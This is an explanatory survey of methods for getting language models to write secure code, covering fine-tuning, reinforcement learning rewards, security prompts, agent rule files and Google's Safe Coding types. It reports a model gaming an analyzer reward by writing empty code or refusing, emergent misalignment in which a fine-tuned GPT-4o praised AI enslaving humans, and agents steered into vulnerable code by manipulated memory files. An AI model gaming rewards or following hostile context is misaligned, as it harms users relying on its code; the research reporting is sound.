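Cleaning the training data changes what a model imitates, while fine-tuning can also correct the model. Developers show it a repaired program beside the faulty one, or have it write programs and then score them. This most closely resembles teaching a programmer through practice and review. Researchers who propose these methods mostly report large gains, but they usually measure security with static analyzers. On tests that run the code and attack it, the gains are often much smaller, and some disappear.

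### Learning from repaired code

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) introduced SVEN, an early method that leaves the model itself unchanged. SVEN trains two "prefixes", short sequences of numbers that the model processes as if they came before the prompt. One steers the model towards secure code and the other towards vulnerable code. The training data consisted of 803 pairs of functions from GitHub, each showing the code before and after a programmer repaired a vulnerability.

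In the lines that the repair changed, the training makes the secure prefix increase the likelihood of the repaired version. Everywhere else, it penalizes the prefix for changing the model's predictions. According to CodeQL, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs generated by CodeGen, a small open model, from 59.1% to 92.3%, while the other prefix lowered it to 36.8%. Training on a collection 19 times larger that nobody had checked gave worse results on both security and general programming than training on the pairs that He and Vechev had checked by hand.

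SafeCoder, from the same group at ETH Zurich, changes the model's own weights. For He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, each training example is an instruction with a secure and a vulnerable program that both carry it out. A one-line database query shows how it works:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = %s", (user_id,))    # secure
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE id = %s" % (user_id,))   # vulnerable
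```

Both lines find user 7. The comma in the secure line passes the number to the database separately from the query. The percent sign in the vulnerable line inserts the number into the query's text, so an attacker who sends `7 OR 1=1` gets every user.

SafeCoder compares the two versions and marks the tokens that differ, here the comma and the percent sign (treating each as one token). It then minimizes two losses:

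L_sec = −log P(comma)

L_vul = −log(1 − P(percent sign))

P is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the instruction and the code so far. If the model assigns 0.1 to the comma, 0.6 to the percent sign and 0.3 to all other tokens combined, then L_sec is 2.30 and L_vul is 0.92, using natural logarithms. If training moves the comma to 0.9 and the percent sign to 0.05, the losses fall to 0.11 and 0.05. L_sec is needed because it falls only when the comma becomes more likely, whereas L_vul would also fall if the probability moved to a third token that broke the query. When a repair changes several tokens, SafeCoder adds up the losses over all of them.

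The rest of the line contributes nothing to either loss. In He and colleagues' data, the changed tokens make up about 9% of a program. When they trained one model on all the tokens instead, the share of its programs that were secure dropped from 92% to 80%. Leaving out L_vul reduced the share to 87%. They also mixed ordinary instructions into the same training run to preserve the model's other abilities.

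Across six small models, SafeCoder raised the share of secure programs to about 90%, compared with 59% to 70% for ordinary instruction training alone. Scores on HumanEval, a standard test of general programming, fell by only one to three points. But He and colleagues measured security and functionality on different tasks. On the security tasks, they discarded code that didn't compile and checked the rest with CodeQL, but ran no functional tests, so a program that was safe only because it did the wrong thing would have counted as a success.

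### Manufacturing the examples

Real security fixes suitable for training are scarce. Jingxuan He and colleagues searched 145 million code changes and found only 465 usable examples, which they combined with the examples from SVEN. Later methods generate their own training examples.

*HexaCoder* (Hajipour, Schönherr and colleagues, 2024) trains models on synthetic pairs of vulnerable and repaired code, using an automatic check to guide the repairs. *ProSec* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2024) starts from descriptions of weakness classes. A language model combines each description with an ordinary programming task to produce a request likely to provoke that weakness. The model being trained writes code for the request, a static analyzer identifies the vulnerable answers, and the model being trained then repairs them using a description of what is wrong. The resulting dataset was seven times the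 size of SafeCoder's.

ProSec depends on an observation by Xu and colleagues that a model could often repair a flaw in code it had just written once someone pointed the flaw out. The training tries to make the model write the repaired version first.

It does this through preference learning, which raises the probability of the better of two answers relative to the worse one. In a common form, the loss for a pair is

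−log σ(β(s_good − s_bad))

where s is the logarithm of how many times more probable an answer has become since training began, β sets the strength, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers grows.

A model trained only on such pairs may start adding the same defence everywhere. If every preferred answer cleans text before printing it, the model may also clean text that should be printed unchanged. ProSec therefore adds pairs in which the request is harmless, the ordinary program is preferred, and the security fix is rejected. These pairs teach the model when a rule doesn't apply, which few security courses spend much time on.

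Programs can also differ in many ways unrelated to security, such as variable names. The formula above compares complete answers, so those differences affect the training too. LPO (localized preference optimization, 2025) compares only the security-relevant tokens, which is the same idea as SafeCoder's marked tokens. Patir and colleagues explain that this keeps the unchanged code from weakening the training signal.

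Xu and colleagues report that models trained on ProSec's data were 25% to 35% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's, with no loss of general ability.

### Rewarding secure programs

Like a programmer who only studies other people's corrections, a model trained only on such corrections gets no feedback on its own code. Reinforcement learning provides that feedback, but the result depends heavily on which outputs are rewarded.

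In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) first gave a model the security rules relevant to each task and had it reason about them before answering. For example, when the request is to load a YAML file, the reasoning should include the fact that `yaml.safe_load` is the safe function, which Kimi K3 missed in the configuration task. They kept the answers that passed automatic checks and fine-tuned the model on them, with only a short reminder in place of the rules. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning on a much larger set of tasks.

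The original reward was 1 if the analyzer found no vulnerability in the answer and 0 otherwise. The model learned to write no code, since an empty answer always passes. The researchers then gave the full reward only to answers that contained secure code, and 0.8 to refusals.

That still leaves an incentive to refuse. If the model's code passes the analyzer with probability p, writing code earns an average reward of p, so refusing earns more reward whenever p is below 0.8. To counter this, Liu and colleagues mixed in ordinary programming tasks and harmless security questions, on which a refusal earns nothing. This seems to have worked. On 589 harmless coding requests, the finished model answered with code that passed the analyzer 97% of the time.

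They compared PurpCode with the older methods on a version of Qwen2.5-14B. Every figure is a percentage, and higher is better.

| Test | Original model | SafeCoder | ProSec | PurpCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval (static analyzer) | 64.9 | 74.4 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| CodeLMSec (static analyzer) | 39.6 | 97.9 | 52.1 | 98.4 |
| CWEval, Python only (runs the code) | 48.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| HumanEval+ (general programming) | 79.9 | 48.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

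PurpCode gains 59 points on CodeLMSec but only four on CWEval. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which fits a set of 25 tasks, so four points would be a single task. The SafeCoder model scored 98% on CodeLMSec even though it had lost much of its ability to program and did badly when tests ran its code, so I wouldn't put much weight on CodeLMSec.

SecCoderX replaces the analyzer with a second language model that has learned to recognize vulnerabilities. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, tell this judge which weakness class each task is likely to provoke, so it only has to look for one kind of flaw. Writing functional tests for all 24,000 training tasks would have cost too much. As a substitute, the reward compares each program with the one the model wrote before training, on the theory that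 a program of similar length and structure probably still works. The formula is

reward = format + security + length + security × length × (1 + similarity)

Format is 1 if the answer marks its code properly. Security is 2 if the judge finds no flaw and 0 if it does. Length is 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 beyond that. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. The similarity values below are invented for illustration:

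| Program | Judge's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same length, similarity 0.9 | Secure | 7.8 |
| Same length | Vulnerable | 2 |
| 40% shorter, similarity 0.6 | Secure | 0.9 |
| Empty | Secure | −3 |
| 75% longer, similarity 0.6 | Secure | −5.4 |

The formula no longer rewards empty programs, but the last row could describe a good repair. The check against path traversal shown earlier takes three lines, and adding it to a four-line function makes the function 75% longer. The formula scores that repair below both an empty file and the original vulnerable code.

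A program can also receive nearly the maximum reward even if it is insecure and doesn't work, because training never runs the code. On four collections of labelled code, the judge missed about 19% of the vulnerable samples, and only 59% of its vulnerability warnings were correct. Training will tend to push a model towards writing code with flaws that the judge misses.

Wu and colleagues report that SecCoderX improves their combined measure by about 10%, while SafeCoder and ProSec reduce it by 14% to 54%. The measure is similar to the secure-and-working rate but gives partial credit for passing some of the functional tests. The 10% is a relative increase; for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the score rose from 32.5% to 35.8%. On CWEval, which runs the code, the score rose by 1.4 points for that model and 3.9 for a smaller one, and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama-7B. The result is modest, but SecCoderX avoided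 the damage that the other two methods caused in the same tests.

All these rewards come only after the program is finished. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a model that scores code block by block, so that a sudden drop in the score points to where the flaw was introduced. They suggest using it as a training reward, but in their experiments they used it only to choose among programs written by an unmodified model. On CWEval, the share of programs that worked rose by 11%, and the share that were both secure and working rose by 13%. Since the two rose by similar amounts, much of the benefit probably came from picking programs that worked. A general-purpose scoring model with no security training also beat the baseline by a wide margin.

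Yu and colleagues left out two popular collections of labelled code because the vulnerable examples were up to three times as long as the secure ones. A model could learn to treat length as a sign of vulnerability, which is another way to score well without learning about security. A judge trained on these collections might reward short programs whether or not they were secure.

Patir and colleagues argue that the reward should depend on both functional tests and attacks. This would close most of the loopholes above, but writing attacks for whole applications is slow and expensive.

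### An independent test

Developers choose the tests for their own methods, and a team that retests a rival's method has its own method to promote. Patir and colleagues tested SafeCoder and PurpCode, neither of which they had developed, on Qwen2.5-14B. They used single functions from CWEval and web applications from BaxBench.

| | Working rate | Secure-and-working rate | Conditional vulnerability rate |
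|---|---|---|---|
| **Functions** | | | |
| Original model | 68.9% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| SafeCoder | 65.5% | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| PurpCode | 51.3% | 30.3% | 41.0% |
| **Web applications** | | | |
| Original model | 12.8% | 3.8% | 70.0% |
| SafeCoder | 17.1% | 8.4% | 50.7% |
| PurpCode | 9.9% | 4.6% | 53.8% |

SafeCoder made practically no difference on single functions. The score fell from 41.2% to 40.3%, a difference of one task out of 119. PurpCode solved 13 fewer tasks than the original model, and its working functions were no safer than the original's.

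SafeCoder did help with web applications, where the number that worked and withstood the attacks rose from 15 to 33 out of 392. More of its applications worked, which would have raised the number to about 20 if they had been as vulnerable as before. The other 13 or so came from safer code. PurpCode's working applications were also safer, but fewer of them worked, so the total rose only from 15 to 18.

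Liu and colleagues built PurpCode for Python, while CWEval covers five languages and BaxBench six. This may partly explain PurpCode's poor results, since it had improved slightly on the Python part of CWEval in Liu and colleagues' own tests. Patir and colleagues also took only one answer per task, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Why general ability suffers

Fine-tuning for security adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else, so a change that makes it write safer database queries can also disturb how it handles unrelated code. SVEN's penalty for changing the model's predictions, SafeCoder's ordinary instructions, ProSec's companion pairs and SecCoderX's similarity score are all meant to limit this. He and Vechev found that the model got worse at general programming if SVEN's penalty was too weak, and didn't become more secure if it was too strong.

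A more specific explanation for SafeCoder's losses in later tests is that the teams applied it to models that had already been through instruction training. SafeCoder was designed to be part of that initial training, and He and colleagues wrote that it didn't address models past that stage. Xu and colleagues had warned that returning to instruction training could lose the benefits of later training.

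Wu and colleagues' results fit that account. SafeCoder lowered Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval+ score from 80% to 62%, but raised the much weaker CodeLlama-7B's score from 26% to 35%. The ordinary instructions mixed into SafeCoder's training were probably better than the data CodeLlama had already been trained on, but worse than Qwen's.

The evidence conflicts on how ProSec affects general programming ability. ProSec slightly improved it in Liu and colleagues' test, but cut Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's HumanEval+ score from 80% to 60% in Wu and colleagues' test. The base models differed, and Wu and colleagues had to reproduce that version of ProSec themselves, so it's hard to say which result is typical.

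### Weakness classes outside the training set

A programmer who has understood SQL injection has a fair chance of recognizing command injection, because both let input become part of an instruction. Fine-tuned models transfer less than one might hope. He and colleagues tested SafeCoder on weakness classes missing from its training data:

| Model | Change in share of secure programs (points) | Share before | Share after |
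|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +9.7 | 57.7% | 67.4% |
| CodeLlama-7B | +1.1 | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2 | −0.5 | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| StarCoder-1B | −4.0 | 61.4% | 57.4% |

Only Mistral improved noticeably, and He and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't generalize strongly. SVEN did somewhat better. Its secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 53% to 77% on four unfamiliar classes, but only from 49% to 57% on another 13.

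This may be because the losses reward a comma in place of a percent sign but include nothing about attackers or untrusted input. A model could learn the general principle from many such examples, but it could also reduce the losses by learning only a list of preferred spellings. Training with these losses is closer to drilling programmers on particular fixes than to teaching them a norm.

One response is to train on more classes of vulnerability. PurpCode's seed examples cover 90, and its training on Python also made code in other languages safer, according to the analyzer. Another response is to train models on how each attack works, as Patir and colleagues propose.

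### The leading laboratories

Academic groups ran nearly all these experiments, on models with at most 32 billion parameters. The companies behind the strongest models could use far more tasks and run attacks against every answer. But published reinforcement learning for code mostly rewards programs for being correct or efficient, as Wu and colleagues note in their SecCoderX paper.

Companies may privately train their models to write secure code, but the models still don't do so reliably. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark of real vulnerabilities, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, solved only a quarter of the tasks securely when the request didn't mention security. General safety training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini, whose developers emphasize safety, against the largest Qwen3 model, for which the researchers found no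 documented safety training. Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini wrote less secure code than the Qwen3 model on two analyzer-based tests.

### When insecure code changes more than the code

Fine-tuning on insecure code can affect behaviour unrelated to programming. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies a vulnerable program without saying so. The resulting model wrote insecure code, but it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised dictators or gave dangerous advice in reply to ordinary questions. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions, where the original GPT-4o never did, and less often on a broader set of questions.

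A model fine-tuned on secure programs showed none of this behaviour. A model trained on the same vulnerable programs, but with user requests that said they were for a computer security class, showed almost none. The vulnerable code alone was therefore not enough to cause the behaviour, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Giving someone code with a flaw they don't know about suggests malice or indifference, while supplying it on request for a class suggests an intention to help.

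Later work supports this reading. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) got similar effects by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, so code is evidently one case among several. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a pattern of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona" strongly influenced the effect.

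A model can write vulnerable code without being hostile. GPT-4o often did so before anyone fine-tuned it, and it answered the same questions harmlessly. A model that simply lacks a security norm looks much more like a careless programmer who copies a faulty log line. Developers who keep vulnerable programs in training data for contrast should present them as mistakes, as SafeCoder and ProSec do, and never as good answers to unsuspecting users.

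Betley and colleagues' results for their secure-code model can't show whether training on secure code makes a model better behaved in general, because the original model already gave no harmful answers to the main questions. The OpenAI team did find that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to undo the misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. But harmless examples from other fields also worked, so secure code may be no better for this purpose than other harmless data.

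The fine-tuning studies give little sign that training a model to write secure code has wider benefits. In He and colleagues' tests, SafeCoder barely changed most models' scores on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ProSec may even make a model more likely to help with cyberattacks. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the share of safe responses to requests for such help fell from 99% to 83% on one test, though it held steady on another.

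## Asking for security in the task description

Asking for secure code takes one sentence, whereas fine-tuning requires training data, computing power and access to the model. Most studies that measure how this request affects programmers use the same task, storing users' passwords.

A program that saves passwords as typed exposes every account to anyone who steals the database. The standard defence is to save a salted hash instead. A hash function scrambles the password in a way that is very hard to reverse. To check a login, the program scrambles the attempted password in the same way and compares the results.

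### Students and freelancers

In *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies*, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2018) gave 40 computer science students at the University of Bonn up to eight hours to program user registration for a social network. They told half the students to store the passwords securely, and told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools are to use. They also split each half between a framework with built-in password storage and one without.

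Of the 20 students who got the security instruction, 14 tried to store the passwords securely and 12 succeeded. Of the 20 who didn't get it, two tried and neither succeeded. Eighteen of the 40 students also appear in an earlier paper by the same group, *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

Eight of the 20 uninstructed students said afterwards that they hadn't known hashing and salting were important. Of another eight who apparently did know, three said that getting the program to work mattered more, two said that security wasn't part of the task, and three gave no reason. Some students may have claimed knowledge to save face, but these self-reports suggest that lacking a norm of writing secure code was about as common as lacking the knowledge.

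The instruction seems to have worked mainly by leading students to look for a solution. All 12 who stored the passwords securely had copied security code from the web.

Many of the students who failed said they would have done better for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired freelancers to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site, offering some €100 and others €200. Of the 43 who completed the job, the researchers excluded one from the statistics for suspecting a study. The table shows how many of the other 42 stored passwords securely in their first submission.

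| Pay offered | Asked for security | Not asked |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 5 of 9 | 1 of 11 |
| €200 | 8 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

Asking for security raised the total from 4 of 21 to 13 of 21, a statistically significant difference. The higher pay had no significant effect, though the groups were too small to rule one out.

Pay did affect whether freelancers took the job. When the description asked for secure storage, 11 of 31 freelancers accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200. Without that request, 12 of 18 accepted €100. Freelancers evidently regard security as extra work, and one who had left it out asked for another €20 to add it. Because people could turn the job down after reading the description, the groups may have differed in more than their instructions.

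Some of the freelancers didn't know how to store passwords securely, even when asked to. Eight used Base64, an encoding that rewrites data using letters, digits and a few symbols. It turns `hunter2` into `aHVudGVyMg==`, which looks scrambled, but anyone can convert it back without a key. One freelancer called it "very tough to decrypt". Six others encrypted the passwords, mostly with a key that contained the site's name. Encryption is unsuitable for storing passwords because anyone who obtains the key can recover them all.

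The researchers also set a low standard for "secure". Of the 13 freelancers who met it after being asked in advance for security, five used MD5, an outdated hash function, without a salt.

When a first submission contained readable passwords, the researchers asked the freelancer to store them securely. Of the 18 freelancers asked, 12 hashed the passwords and six switched to Base64 or encryption. One freelancer called the change "a piece of cake" and made it in ten minutes, using unsalted MD5.

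### Writing a specification first

A less direct approach is to make programmers plan before they write code. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 138 people with programming experience to write code or pseudocode for storing a password, and had 61 of them write a specification first. The researchers scored the results on the seven-point scale from the Bonn studies, which gives points for features such as a hash, a random salt and enough rounds of hashing.

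The group that had to write a specification averaged 1.03 points, against 0.47 for everyone else (p = 0.024). The gap widened to 1.03 against 0.38 after excluding people who said they had planned without being told to. The first comparison is more trustworthy because it preserves the random assignment.

Either way, the benefit is small. Only two of the 138 participants reached a score of 6, which corresponds to good industry practice, and 38% hashed the password at all. A plan gives programmers a chance to think about security, but the exercise included no instruction to use it that way.

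### Programmers with AI assistants

AI assistants can write code that hashes passwords, so they might make the instruction unnecessary. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) repeated the freelancer experiment in 2024 with 80 developers in four groups of 20, who this time knew they were in a study. The table shows how many in each group stored readable passwords in their first submission.

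| | No instruction about AI | Told to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked for security | 15 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Asked for security | 3 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Asking developers for security made a large difference, but telling them to use AI made no clear difference. Among developers who were told to use AI and said they did, 12 of the 15 who weren't asked for security submitted code that left passwords readable, compared with none of the 13 who were asked.

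Those 13 could lead us to overrate the assistants. In the same group, six of the seven people who didn't use AI submitted readable passwords, but they had already ignored one instruction and may have read the task less carefully.

In a smaller laboratory study in the same paper, one student asked ChatGPT about checking passwords. Its answer recommended bcrypt, a suitable hash function, along with several functional changes. The student adopted all the suggestions except bcrypt, and later said they hadn't been aware of the security issue.

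Asking for security after submission worked about as well as asking in the task description. Yardim and colleagues asked everyone whose code stored passwords in readable form to store them securely, and 35 of 41 sent a new version. The average score of the group given no security instructions rose from 1.3 to 5.2 out of 7. Most of those who declined believed their passwords were already safe.

### A short reminder for models

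Patir and colleagues tried the same thing on models by adding a general security reminder to the prompt. They also tested recursive criticism, in which a model reviews its own program for problems and then rewrites it. They used both methods on the single functions and web applications from their study of the knowledge-action gap.

| Model and task | Prompt | Working rate | Secure-and-working rate | Conditional vulnerability rate |
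|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, functions | Plain | 84.9% | 60.5% | 28.7% |
| | Reminder | 82.4% | 72.3% | 12.2% |
| | Recursive criticism | 59.7% | 57.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, applications | Plain | 52.6% | 34.2% | 35.0% |
| | Reminder | 53.8% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| | Recursive criticism | 38.5% | 30.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, functions | Plain | 68.9% | 41.2% | 40.2% |
| | Reminder | 68.1% | 42.9% | 37.0% |
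| | Recursive criticism | 48.7% | 37.0% | 24.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, applications | Plain | 12.8% | 3.8% | 70.0% |
| | Reminder | 12.2% | 5.1% | 58.3% |
| | Recursive criticism | 13.5% | 7.4% | 45.3% |

The reminder helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini most on functions, where its secure-and-working rate rose by 12 points. Since the model wrote only one program per task with each prompt, some of that gain could be luck. Patir and colleagues checked this by comparing the two results for each task. With the reminder, 20 tasks went from failing the security test to passing it, and six went the other way. The other 93 of the 119 tasks had the same result both times, so they don't help show which prompt is better.

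If the reminder did nothing, each of the 26 changed tasks would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of six or fewer heads in 26 tosses is

[C(26, 0) + C(26, 1) + … + C(26, 6)] / 2^26 = 313,912 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.0047

The test also counts splits this uneven in the other direction, which doubles the figure to p = 0.009, so luck alone would rarely produce such a result. The same calculation for the functional tests, where six tasks started working and nine stopped, gives p = 0.607, so there is no sign that the reminder broke the code.

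The gains came mostly from functions that had worked but were vulnerable. Their number fell from 29 to 12, which suggests that in many of these cases the model could already write a safe version but hadn't done so without the reminder. Qwen gained only two functions from the same reminder.

Applications improved less, partly because a security reminder doesn't help a model build a server that runs. Nearly half of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's applications failed the functional tests with either prompt. Even if the reminder had made every working application secure, at most 53.8% of all applications would have been both secure and working. The reminder also did less for the applications that worked, 29% of which were still vulnerable.

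### When a model criticizes its own code

Recursive criticism produced the safest working functions in these tests. Only three of GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini's 71 working functions were vulnerable. But the plain prompt had produced 101 working functions, and 72 of those were secure, compared with 68 under recursive criticism.

One of the broken functions had to encrypt data in AES's CBC mode. This mode needs an unpredictable starting value for each message, and the security test checked for that. After reviewing its code, the model switched to GCM, a stronger mode that also detects tampering. In Python, the difference would look roughly like this:

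```python
# What the task called for
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_CBC, iv=get_random_bytes(16))

# The kind of change the model made
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)
```

The functional test failed because it tried to decrypt the GCM output in CBC mode, as existing software might. GCM would be a reasonable choice for a new system, but keeping CBC and using a random starting value would have been a smaller change and would have passed both tests.

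Qwen made a similar mistake in a task that required the output of `ls -l`, a command that lists files. To prevent command injection, it replaced the command with its own code for reading the folder. The new code stopped the attack but failed the functional test.

Qwen's web applications were an exception. The number that were both secure and working rose from 15 to 29 out of 392, and the total number that worked, whether secure or not, rose slightly. A second attempt may have let this weaker model fix ordinary bugs too.

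### Naming the exact rule

A general reminder leaves the model to work out which rule matters, so Patir and colleagues also tried prompts that named the rules relevant to each task. Averaged over both kinds of task, these prompts raised the share of working programs that were secure by 12.4 percentage points compared with the plain prompt, but lowered the rate of programs that were both secure and working by 1.1 points.

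Both figures can be right because fewer programs worked. Suppose that 60 of 100 programs work with the plain prompt and 36 of those (60%) are secure. If naming the rule then breaks 11 of the vulnerable programs and one of the secure ones, 48 programs still work and 35 of those (73%) are secure, a rise of 13 points even though no program became safer.

These numbers are invented. In the real experiment, the rules probably did make some programs safer, but the rise among working programs doesn't prove that.

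Patir and colleagues recommend giving the model an implementation plan as well as a rule. For a database query, the plan would be to pass the user's values separately from the query text and leave the rest of the code unchanged. A rule such as "validate input" doesn't specify where to change the program or how much of it to keep.

### Rule files

Developers who use coding agents can put a security reminder in a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` instead of typing it each time. The agent scaffold loads the file at the start of every session. For example, the file could include an instruction to remove line breaks from outside input before logging it.

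In August 2025 OpenSSF published a guide to writing security instructions for these files. It recommends keeping the instructions concise, specific and actionable. In *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain that models learn from a lot of insecure code, so anyone who wants secure code has to ask for it. The guide advises against telling a model that it is a security expert, according to the technology news site The Stack. It also recommends recursive criticism, according to the summary *OpenSSF Security Guide for AI Code Assistants* (2026). Given Patir and colleagues' results, a developer who uses recursive criticism should rerun the functional tests afterwards.

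Project CodeGuard, the training company Secure Code Warrior and others offer ready-made security rules. Help Net Security's *Free AI coding security rules now available on GitHub* describes Secure Code Warrior's free collection. Most projects don't seem to use such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files, of which only 14.8% contained anything about security.

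There is little direct evidence on whether a good security file makes an agent's code safer. Most studies measure whether agents complete their tasks or follow the instructions:

- Gloaguen and colleagues found that instruction files didn't significantly improve agents' success on programming tasks and raised costs by over 20%, as *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) reports. Other controlled studies have had mixed results, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).
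- *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes a system called ContextCov, which turns the rules in a file into automatic checks outside the model. Agents complied 88.3% of the time with these checks, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt.

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), a team at Bochum, tested the opposite of security files: files that presented defensive checks as bad engineering. A forceful version called each redundant check "a betrayal of the architecture". The team gave these files to three agents, including Claude Code, for 36 tasks in real C and C++ projects, then attacked the resulting code.

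The files changed the share of secure programs by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Across 204 comparisons, the program was secure only with the file in 15 cases and only without it in another 15, which is what chance would produce. With one run per task, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

A file asking for security could have more effect than these files did, because an agent may accept advice to add checks even if it resists advice to remove them. In their reasoning, agents sometimes described the file as an attack. Still, the files sometimes influenced the code. In one task, Claude Code reported that it had added no extra checks because `CLAUDE.md` said not to. That program was vulnerable, while the one it wrote without the file was secure.

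### Context that has nothing to do with security

Other parts of the context can also affect whether a model writes secure code. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller cite XOXO, which attacks coding assistants by editing nearby project code without changing what the code does. They describe earlier work in which this kind of manipulated context made models write vulnerable code more often.

An innocent request can have a similar effect. In Yardim and colleagues' laboratory study, ChatGPT first told a student to use bcrypt with a salt. The student couldn't get the library to load, so they asked how to hash a password without adding a library. ChatGPT then supplied much less secure code that used SHA-256, a fast general-purpose hash function, with no salt.

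A security reminder is one of many influences on the code a model writes, so a reminder that works in a short test prompt may have less effect in a large project, where the model also reads thousands of lines of existing code.

### Whether a reminder can replace a norm

A model that needs a reminder still lacks a security norm, as the Bonn students did. This arguably matters less for models, because somebody has to keep reminding a programmer, whereas a standing instruction takes almost no effort and the scaffold loads it every time. A vendor could even add the reminder to every request, so that users get safer code without asking.

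This is a good answer for many purposes, because someone who receives a secure program has little reason to care whether the model needed a reminder. But loading an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists user reports of Claude Code dropping rules from `CLAUDE.md` as long sessions filled up. The model may never read rules kept in other files. In a study that *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* describes, agents working without a reminder opened a project's policy on AI contributions in only 12 of 347 runs.

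Standing instructions can also become outdated. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex CLI followed an obsolete instruction file in about 90% of choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that followed the current code from 4.2% to 91.4%. A security file that still recommended MD5 could do harm in the same way.

A security reminder also can't make up for decisions that nobody has made, which is probably why it barely helped Wu and colleagues' agents avoid information exposure and server-side request forgery.

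## Safe languages, libraries and defaults

A language or library can make an unsafe program fail to compile or run, whereas a security reminder works only if the programmer or model acts on it at every sink. Google calls its version of this approach Safe Coding and has enforced it across its JavaScript code since 2018.

### A sink that accepts only one type

Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, explain the method with a page that shows users what they searched for. In outline, the unsafe version is:

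```typescript
const keyword = new URLSearchParams(location.search).get("kw") ?? "";
const box = document.getElementById("kw")!;
box.innerHTML = keyword;
```

The program reads the search term from the page's address and puts it on the page through `innerHTML`. That property is the sink, because the browser treats any text assigned to it as HTML, which can contain a script. An attacker can post a link with a script in place of the search term. The script then runs in the browser of anyone who clicks the link, with access to their account on the site. This is DOM-based cross-site scripting, named after the Document Object Model, the browser's internal representation of a page.

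The usual rule is to clean untrusted text before it reaches the sink. But text often passes through servers and databases on its way there, so a programmer looking at the last line may not know whether someone has already cleaned it. Safe Coding records this in the value's type. The compiler rejects every direct assignment to `innerHTML`, without trying to work out which ones are dangerous. A library offers a replacement function that accepts only values of type `SafeHtml`, and application code can't create such values itself. In simplified form:

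```typescript
box.innerHTML = keyword;                            // rejected: banned sink
setInnerHtml(box, keyword);                         // rejected: plain text
setInnerHtml(box, SafeHtml.sanitize(keyword));      // accepted
```

Only the library's "builder" functions can produce a `SafeHtml` value. One builder accepts text written in the program's source code, which an attacker can't influence. Another strips the input of anything that could run a script, and a third fills in a template and escapes the inserted values. The last converts any text, but the compiler rejects each use until a security engineer has reviewed it.

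If the program compiles, every value that reaches the sink came from a builder or from an approved exception. Security engineers can therefore review the builders and the exceptions instead of every page that displays text. *Safe Coding* (2025), a paper from Google's security engineering team, applies the same reasoning to other risky operations. For database queries, the type guarantees that the query text comes only from trusted fragments and that users' values are passed separately.

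Trusted Types brings a similar check into the browser. Kotowicz's *Trusted Types* (2021) reports that attackers can inject scripts through about 60 browser functions, which reject plain strings at runtime if a site turns the feature on. The check also covers code that the compiler never checked, such as old libraries and debugging tools.

### Results at Google

Wang, Bangert and Kern followed one product under heavy development by a few dozen frontend engineers. Outside researchers reported ten DOM-based cross-site scripting flaws in the year before the team adopted the new functions, two in the year of the change and one in the year after.

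Those numbers are small, and researchers may have looked elsewhere. The company-wide pattern is more convincing. DOM-based flaws made up a shrinking share of serious reports from outsiders, and a growing share of those flaws came from old code exempt from the checks, even though the amount of exempt code was falling. We would expect this if new code had become safer.

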